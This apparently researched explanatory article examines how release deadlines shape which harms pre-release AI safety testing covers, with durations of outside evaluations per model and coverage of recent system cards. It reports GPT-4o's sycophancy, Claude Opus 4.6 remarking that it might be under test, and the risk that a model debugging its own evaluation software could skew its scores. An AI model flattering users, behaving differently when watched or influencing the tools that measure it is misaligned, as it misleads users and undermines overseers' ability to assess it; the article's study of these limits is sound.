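# How Release Deadlines Shape Which Harms AI Safety Testing Covers

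## What is tested before an AI model is released

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and sometimes outside specialists test what the model can do and how it behaves. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Testers check whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one and whether it would do harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or giving bad advice to a person in distress. The time they have with the model before its release, called the evaluation window, is often only days.

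Some harms take longer to appear than the testing window before release. These slow-onset harms appear only after weeks or months of repeated use. For example, a user might gradually come to prefer a chatbot to friends. A harm's onset delay is the time between first exposure and the point at which someone could see the harm. If this delay is longer than the testing window, a model can pass every test and the harm can still appear later, unless the testers have found an early sign to measure instead.

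Testers also miss harms because nobody had written a test for them, or nobody saw a reason to run an existing one. Another month would not have helped in those cases, but from outside they are hard to distinguish from harms missed for lack of time. Anyone who plans or judges the testing of a release therefore has to ask whether it could have found a given harm. The coverage of a round of testing is the set of harms it could have detected had they been present.

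### From finished model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's pre-release checks in some detail. OpenAI published it on 2 May, days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments, finds that risk management varies a great deal between the leading companies, so OpenAI's list is an example rather than an industry standard.

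The process starts with a candidate model, which OpenAI makes by training a base model further on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company rates them by several signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them), and the training shifts the model toward answers that rate highly. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. For an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff often tried many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it. A fault that comes only from the combination therefore cannot appear until rather late in the process.

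The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed or simulated prompts, without real users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These tests are quick and repeatable, so a company can run the same set on the old and new models and compare the scores. The meaning of a score depends on how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it fills some sets with cases chosen because they are likely to draw a bad answer. The conversations of interest are so rare in ordinary use that a random sample would contain hardly any. A 10% failure rate on such a set therefore does not mean that 10% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

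Many offline evaluations are proxy measures, which measure something quick to observe in place of a harm that is slow to appear. A tester with one week cannot watch a user for three months for signs of emotional dependence, but can count how often the model encourages a lonely user to stay in the chat. Establishing whether that count predicts dependence requires research with real users.

Before each launch, OpenAI's experts also talk with the new model at length, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and they judge whether the model feels right in use. Because they follow no fixed list of questions, they can notice things that nobody had thought to measure. But their impressions have no pass mark, so they are easy to overrule when test scores are good.

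Safety evaluations test whether a model meets the company's minimum safety standard. OpenAI tested whether malicious users could get direct help with harmful acts, and how the model answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For models that might be among the most capable ("frontier" models), it also tested for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

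It also used red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, red teams can adapt to the system they are testing. Their results depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

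After the safety checks, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, in which some real users get a new version and others the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and patterns of use. This is the only check on the list in which members of the public use the model for their own purposes over time, so it is the only one in which a slow-onset harm could begin. But the measures were poorly suited to catching such a harm, because someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may well rate it highly and use it more.

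For big launches, OpenAI describes its safety testing in a system card, a document that reports how a developer tested a model and what it found. Smaller updates got less testing and reporting. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025. Under the process as described, such an update could be released without frontier-risk checks or red teaming if nobody thought it raised the model's capabilities or introduced a risky new feature.

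### Which checks could stop a launch

A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops or delays a release. At the start of May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used these tests more to track progress between models than to delay launches. Its launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. Experts could raise doubts, which the company could weigh against other results, as it did before deciding to launch the GPT-4o update.

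OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, set out the company's rules then in force for the most serious dangers. Every model within its scope went through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with score thresholds fixed in advance. Staff reported the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group could accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as red teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. If a model reached the threshold that OpenAI labelled High, the company could not deploy it without safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's leadership approved or rejected the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

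These rules covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be included, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The last criterion meant that the damage would be felt at once or that no feasible measure could repair it. A slow harm could in principle qualify as irremediable, but not if the company could reverse it by changing the model. OpenAI excluded persuasion, saying it did not fit the criteria, and studied its models' effects on emotional well-being outside these rules.

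There is a reasonable argument for spending scarce testing time before release on damage that nobody can undo, since a company can correct a gradual harm once it appears. The argument depends on somebody looking for gradual harms after release and finding them before many people have suffered.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust the level of protection it required if a rival released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announced the change, and its safeguards remained stronger than the rival's.

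After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its only evidence was proxy measures or expert impressions. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch. In October 2025 it expanded its standard safety tests for future releases to cover emotional reliance on the model and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

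The figures from that October show that a large problem can go unmeasured when a test is missing. In an addendum to the system card for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that it had created new test prompts for emotional reliance with that launch. On an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the behaviour it wanted, and the version people had been using since August at 50%. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the 50% is weak evidence about everyday use, and the evaluation grades the model's replies without tracking users over months. Still, the August version already had this shortfall when it was released. An extra month with the old tests would probably not have found it, but the new test could have measured it without waiting for any user to become dependent.

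OpenAI has changed its rules since May 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site assessments that began the same month, carried out by the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The May 2025 sequence describes only that period, so a reader judging a later release needs the rules that applied to it.

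### Why releases have dates

A company usually has a release date in mind, which limits how long it can test a model. Competition is a large part of the reason. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. A competitor's expected launch can therefore set the date or bring it forward. The company may also have said it will present the model at a particular event, investors may expect a product by a certain quarter, and managers may have targets for user numbers that only a new release will meet. Frequent releases add to the pressure because each round of testing has to finish before the next begins. In April 2025, OpenAI gave its faster pace of deployment as a reason for relying on automated tests. A week's delay directly reduces a company's sales, but the company has less reason to spend money on preventing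 harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

### What a release date can change

The most obvious effect of a release deadline is to limit how long tests run. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing tools and public tests, but usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The European Union's code of practice sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models, but evaluators have sometimes had about a week. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of staff, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. For many tests, the total hours matter most, and a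 company can make up for a short window by hiring more people. Hiring more people doesn't help with harms that develop slowly, because a hundred testers who each use a model for one day provide no information about what happens to someone on the hundredth day of use.

A release deadline can also determine which tests a company runs. An automated evaluation that finishes overnight fits almost any schedule, but a laboratory study or a long trial with users may not. When those are left out, the remaining tests tend to cover harms that show up in a single exchange. The deadline explains a missing test only if the company had the test and dropped it for lack of time, not if it never had one.

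Developers often keep changing a model while others test it, so testers who need to start early may receive a different checkpoint, or version, from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during a window of 20 business days, enough to make the evaluators' version too different from the released one. A longer window can therefore make the results less relevant, unless the developer stops changing the model or the testers repeat the main tests on the final version. Testing described as lasting four weeks may mean four weeks with an earlier checkpoint and two days with the released one.

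Finally, a release date affects who can delay the launch. OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. But the company committed to briefing that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and a routine update may not count as one. Two months before a launch, a safety team that wants another week may only have to ask its manager. Once the company has announced the date, the team has to persuade an executive to break a public promise. If the results arrive the evening before the launch, the people with the authority to stop it may not have read them.

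A company can release a model to different users on different dates. In a staged release, it gives the new version to a growing share of users, with a check before each increase, so that it has more ways to respond if something unexpected goes wrong. It can also keep a holdback group of users on the old version to measure differences that emerge later. For slow-onset harms, a holdback group makes post-release monitoring, the systematic search for harm among real users, much more informative. If signs of distress rise among users in the third month, a company with nobody left on the old version will struggle to tell whether the new model caused the rise.

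## Establishing how long testing lasted

To find out how long testers had with a model, readers usually have to combine information from the developer's system card, outside evaluators' reports, press accounts and sometimes court records. The figures often differ. For the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, they range from one week to more than two months. Most of the difference arises because the figures refer to different testers, versions of the model or kinds of day.

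### What a figure can measure

Calendar access is the time between the day testers receive a model and the day it is released. Working time is the part of that period they spend testing it. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window, which included at least two or three days of red teaming. This example comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the Substack writer miclchen compiled public statements. Miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to go to the original documents for verified information.

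Even when the exact dates are known, people can honestly report different lengths for the same testing period. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, received OpenAI's o1-preview on Tuesday 3 September 2024 and finished its evaluation six days later, on Monday 9 September. If nobody worked over the weekend, METR had five working days, counting the first and the last. Counting from when METR received the model to when OpenAI released it, on 12 September, gives nine days.

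The same kind of counting probably explains a discrepancy between two accounts of METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that the work spanned 15 days, and METR wrote that it took three weeks, a period that contains 15 working days.

Outside evaluators also do only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had an earlier checkpoint of that model for seven days. METR wrote that its access began a week before release, according to a copy of its account held by the Longterm Wiki. OpenAI's staff ran automated evaluations for severe risks throughout training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. The seven days therefore measure METR's access to one earlier version, not the total time spent testing GPT-4.5.

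Similarly, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest scores from any of them in its final assessment of dangerous capabilities, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Such internal testing has no obvious first day, so a single figure for its length would mean little. Staff can still run short of time at the end. Anthropic disclosed that its teams, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software they were using to evaluate it.

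Any figure for how long testing lasted also needs to identify the version tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model, which makes the early start much less of a problem. The institute could not do the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards and confirmed the fix through its own red teaming. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute was unable to run proper tests on the final configuration. The institute therefore had effectively no time to check the fix on the released version, however long it had spent testing earlier ones.

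### How far to trust each source

System cards are good evidence for a specific date or number of days, because the evaluator could contradict a false one. They are weaker as a full account of the testing, since the developer chooses which evaluators to name and how precise to be. Google, for example, said only that outside groups had a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Developers also edit the cards after publishing them, so it helps to keep a dated copy. Anthropic amended the Opus 4.6 card twice in the week after release, and OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it.

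Evaluators know best how long they worked, but they may not be free to publish everything. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes similar constraints on METR's GPT-5 report. These arrangements make a published duration more believable, because both sides have seen it, but they also make an omission harder to interpret.

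Journalists can find out about internal testing that a company has not described. Their sources are often anonymous, so it helps to check how many there were, how close they were to the work, and whether the company disputes the reported length of testing or only the conclusions drawn from it. Later articles that only repeat the first one don't make it more reliable.

Court records vary even more, because a complaint contains allegations and a lawyer's question may assume something nobody has proved. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk's lawyer asked an expert on non-profit governance about a release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Piedmont Exedra reported that the expert was giving an opinion on facts the lawyer hoped to prove, so the answer is not evidence that the release happened that way.

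Sworn testimony from a participant carries more weight, though often on a narrower point. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony is first-hand evidence of a conversation about skipping a review, but it does not establish how many days testing lasted. Tabios (2026) reported the outcome of the case in May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict on Musk's claims does not establish which witness was right about a particular model.

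### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed one set of safety evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

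OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI's system card for the model seems at first to support Held, because it gives a much longer testing period. It dates the work of outside red teamers from early March to late June, with roughly ten weeks of that work before the launch.

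OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, had one week for its tests. A representative of that team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the duration. The representative thought a week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed", and said the company was rethinking its approach. Disgruntled employees and the team's representative therefore agreed on the one-week figure, though they disagreed about whether the process was good enough.

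The representative also described several weeks of preparation and some testing of an earlier version, so the week covers only the team's time with the version intended for launch. In April, the team and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the evaluations gave an alarming result, OpenAI would instead release an older version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested. In the last few weeks before the launch, the team also held dry runs so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The fallback plan was sensible, but it could help only if a week was long enough for the evaluations to produce an alarming result.

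The ten weeks cover different people doing different work. OpenAI asked its red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk and stress-test safeguards as the company developed them, especially those for speech. They had access to snapshots from various stages of training. The card gives dates for the whole programme but not for any individual's access, so a red teamer could have worked throughout or for only three days in March. The figure of ten weeks before launch is miclchen's inference from the programme's dates and the launch date.

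About six weeks of the programme came after 13 May, probably because OpenAI did not release everything at once. Held said that the company had initially delayed some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The product therefore had more than one evaluation window, since testing of the text model had closed in May but testing of those features was still open in June.

All three statements can therefore be true. The preparedness team had about a week with the launch version, outside red teamers had access to earlier snapshots for much longer, and OpenAI believed it had completed the tests it required. Held's statement is a judgement about quality, which the length of testing cannot confirm or refute.

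Meyer (2024) gives a second press figure in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, citing sources who said that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. Nine days can be one working week plus the weekends on either side, so the two figures may describe the same period. They may also count from different events. Without the dates, the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about a week."

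Lawsuits that repeat the one-week figure add no evidence for it unless they cite their own documents or witnesses, since the figure may have come from the Post's story. People repeating the claim can also easily change "the preparedness team had a week" to "OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week", which the system card contradicts.

Neither figure shows whether testing lasted long enough to detect a slow-onset harm. The preparedness team was looking for catastrophic risks, and a ten-week programme does not necessarily mean that anyone used the model daily for ten weeks. The launch figures also do not show how OpenAI tested later updates under the same name, including the one it withdrew in April 2025.

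### Reported testing times since GPT-4

The table below lists outside testing except where it names an internal team. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come directly from the developers' system cards. Most of the others are miclchen's quotations from cards and evaluators' reports, so they are worth checking against the originals before anyone bases a decision on them. The last column gives each period in weekdays, counting the first and last days and ignoring public holidays.

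| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; no individual duration | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Programme ran from early March, continuing after launch | About 50 before launch |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | About 5 |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
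| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in a single week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of evaluation | 20 of access, about 15 of work |
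| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September; less than a week | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, from 4 November | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6, if calendar days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days, early snapshot | 3 |
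| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two checkpoints | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview 26 June 2026 | METR | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra, card dated 3 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means the duration still needs to be checked in the developer's and evaluators' documents. It may already have been published, and the label is no reason to assume the testing was short.

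A row can omit other testers of the same model. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, and a separate group spent two weeks on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so its work does not count as independent testing. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described that arrangement as "fairly short notice".

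Subtracting the delivery date from the launch date can overstate how long testing lasted, as Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 shows. Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on 26 January. The model launched on 5 February, 12 days after the first delivery, but only eight weekdays fell between those dates. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less than the whole interval. It ultimately gave no formal assessment.

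GPT-5.6 Sol raises a different difficulty because it was released in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and planned general availability in the following weeks. A test in early July would have come after release for those partners but before it for everyone else. For ordinary users, the testing window ends at general availability. METR received the final checkpoint as well as a "railfree" version, so its results should apply to the released model more directly than results from an early snapshot would.

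### GPT-4 in India

The question of when real users first had access to a model also affects the oldest row in the table. GPT-4 officially launched in March 2023, but Microsoft had already given people in India access to it through its search engine, Bing. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

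Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises findings that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from lower in the company or before anyone knew that Microsoft would go ahead. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

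On 7 May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Testimony under oath is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, but only the transcript would show whether Campbell saw this happen or heard about it from colleagues.

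Microsoft's own statements matter more here. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests, but the company later confirmed that it was. A company has little reason to admit this if it isn't true. In 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That could be accurate about 2020 but still mislead readers about the tests in 2022.

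In a separate document, Microsoft wrote that the joint board had established its processes in 2021 and had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. This is consistent with the testimony, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the first users in India had tried it but before its official launch. Without a date, a statement that a board reviewed a model does not show that the review protected anyone.

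OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's March 2023 launch. This is the longest evaluation window in the table, but it did not apply to the people in India who used the model in 2022. They used it at most five months after recruitment began, and possibly before.

### Twenty business days

These durations can be compared with figures in two documents from 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, gives a figure of at least 20 business days for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". A small update might therefore fall outside AEF-1's figure but still be covered by the code's.

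Twenty business days is four calendar weeks. GPT-5 is the only model in the table for which a single named evaluator may have had that much access. METR's access began on 10 July, exactly 20 weekdays before release, but it is unclear whether it continued until release. METR spent about three weeks on the evaluation, or about three quarters of the 20-day yardstick, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the yardstick.

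A short outside evaluation does not by itself show that a company broke the code. Both documents leave room for exceptions, and the company's own evaluators may have had more time. Several models in the table came out before either document existed, so 20 days is a useful comparison for them, but nobody had asked their developers to meet it.

Adding up different evaluators' time does not solve the problem either. If four organisations each spend one working week on separate risks, the total is 20 days, but no risk has been tested for more than five.

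### Whether windows have shrunk

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. According to two summaries of the report, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but now had days, sometimes less than a week, for new models such as o3. One current tester called the change "reckless", and the newspaper's sources attributed it to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

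OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee criticised testing checkpoints instead of final models, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates how much testing time fell. Six months was the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme, while "days" was the time that particular testers had. METR had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, so the newspaper's figure cannot have applied to every tester of o3. Comparing whole programmes gives a smaller drop, from about seven months for GPT-4 to ten weeks before launch for GPT-4o. That is still a large reduction in a little over a year, but it rests on two models, and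 neither figure measures the hours worked.

Later testing times varied rather than declining steadily. METR had five weekdays each for OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, about 15 each for o3 and GPT-5, and then about ten for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That last model's name suggests a specialised version within the GPT-5 family, for which a shorter evaluation may be easier to justify. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was always short, with at most five weekdays for Sonnet 4.5, probably six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Three observations are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that Anthropic was moving towards 20 days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted longer time frames in some recent evaluations but found that outside evaluators still generally had days rather than weeks.

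All of these comparisons depend on what people choose to disclose. miclchen includes only models with a publicly reported testing duration, whether specific or approximate, and warns that they may not represent the industry. A developer has more reason to advertise a long testing period than a short one, which would make normal practice look better than it is. Other disclosures could make it look worse, because evaluators often mention time to explain the limits of their work, as METR did when it wrote that it had "only three weeks" with o3, and employees are more likely to call a reporter about a rushed launch than an unhurried one.

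METR had far longer to test GPT-5 than o1-preview, so testing time has not fallen with every new model. Still, many outside evaluators have had a week or less. It is much harder to tell whether the typical window is getting shorter. A sound comparison would follow the same evaluator across similar models and count days the same way each time. It would also need the testing dates for launches that nobody complained or boasted about.

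## Finding which tests a deadline removes

A test fits an evaluation window if, before the release date, testers can run it, mark the results and show them to whoever approves the release. To find out which tests a deadline removes, a planner can list every test the team would like to run and estimate how long each stage takes: designing or adapting the test, recruiting any participants, running it, marking it, repeating whatever went wrong, and reporting. Only the stages that can't start until the model arrives count against the window. The team can do the rest months earlier, which is why OpenAI's preparedness team held dry runs before the launch version of GPT-4o arrived.

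Suppose the testing window is ten working days. Running 5,000 stored prompts and having another model mark the answers might take one night, plus a day to check the results and a day to report them. A new test for an ability that earlier models lacked might take five days to design, three to run, two to repeat after a software fault and two to report. That makes twelve days, so the team either drops the test or skips the repeat. A trial in which volunteers use the model every day for six weeks takes 30 working days before marking starts. These numbers are invented, but the order of the three tests from shortest to longest is realistic.

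Tests that would fit before the deadline still compete for the same engineers and computers, and a written threshold makes a test much more likely to be run. If a company's rules require a biology result before release, skipping the biology test breaks the rules, but nobody has to explain skipping a test that no rule mentions. A deadline is therefore least likely to remove an automated test with a threshold and most likely to remove a long, optional study with human participants.

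Longer windows let testers build tests for the particular model, but Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access can partly make up for a short window. A tester who can see the probability the model assigned to each possible word needs fewer repeated runs to estimate how it behaves. Extra documents help less, because testers in a hurry may not have time to read them. The paper draws on published reports and discussions with experts rather than an experiment with windows of different lengths. It explains well how a deadline would limit which tests are run, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

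### Work that testers could not finish

When METR tested o1-preview in September 2024, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR tests models as agents, with added software that lets them run commands and work through a task in many steps. Changes to that software had raised o1-preview's scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so a low score might have reflected METR's set-up rather than the model's abilities.

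In six days, METR could show that the model was capable of some things, but not that it was incapable of others. A company deciding whether a release is safe mostly needs to know what the model can't do, and short tests are poor evidence of that, even if the model fails many of them. A developer can help by sharing its own findings. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has since confirmed to METR that METR's results did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

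Apollo Research's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, without substantial new experiments. It expected these to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and its work is not evidence for or against the model's safety.

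This is one of the clearest public cases of a short window removing a test. Apollo had access to the model and a reason to run new experiments, and it said lack of time was the obstacle. But more time would have helped only if Apollo could have worked out how to test a model that suspects it is being tested.

A deadline can also weaken a test without removing it. Under time pressure, Anthropic's teams used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. It did not think this was a significant concern for Opus 4.6, but warned that staff on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand. The disclosure doesn't show that any score was wrong. To check, someone would have to repeat part of the testing with tools the model had not touched, which a tight schedule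 discourages.

Errors in evaluation software can reach published results. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, 19 days after publishing the system card. It had run the evaluation with the wrong settings. OpenAI did not blame the schedule. A second run before release might have caught the error, but only if the testers had also checked the settings.

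Sometimes a quick test stops being informative before anyone has built a slower replacement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had decided in advance that test scores below certain levels would rule this ability out. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Anthropic said it might build tests with longer tasks. A survey is much faster than a test whose tasks last weeks, but Anthropic did not say that the launch date had prevented it from using such a test.

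### What recent system cards cover

System cards from autumn 2026 show which tests companies now run before a release. The table below draws on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (3 September), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September). It also draws on *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and quotes the card's biology results.

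Delusion has no row of its own because OpenAI tests for it under "mental health". OpenAI used that label for concerns such as psychosis and mania when it described this work in October 2025. "Unconfirmed" means that the detail still needs to be checked in the company's documents. The table leaves out Google's Gemini 4, for which every detail is unconfirmed.

| Harm | Model | Method | Length | Effect on release |
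|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Teams use the model on research tasks and graders mark their reports | 16 hours | A threshold decides which safeguards the model needs |
| Biological, chemical and cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 | Tests for the High or Critical capability level | Unconfirmed | Reaching a level calls for stronger safeguards |
| Agents breaking restrictions | GPT-6 Astra | Automated tasks in simulated workplaces; simulated use by OpenAI's staff | One task at a time | Alignment tests could block use by staff |
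| Self-harm | GPT-6 Astra | Difficult conversations; simulated users who react to the replies | Extended conversations, no number of turns given | Not described as blocking |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated users; separate tests for under-18s | Extended conversations, no number of turns given | Not described as blocking |
| Mental health, including psychosis and mania | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated users | Extended conversations, no number of turns given | Not described as blocking |
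| Child safety and mental health | Claude Opus 5.5 | Standard safety tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Covert influence campaigns | Claude Opus 5.5 | Conversations of several turns; a simulated campaign | Several turns | Released despite a worse result in conversations |

OpenAI's sections on internal use, unsafe requests, jailbreaks and health use the word "blocking" only for the alignment tests OpenAI ran before its staff could use Astra widely. Even the most serious thresholds don't necessarily stop a release. Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

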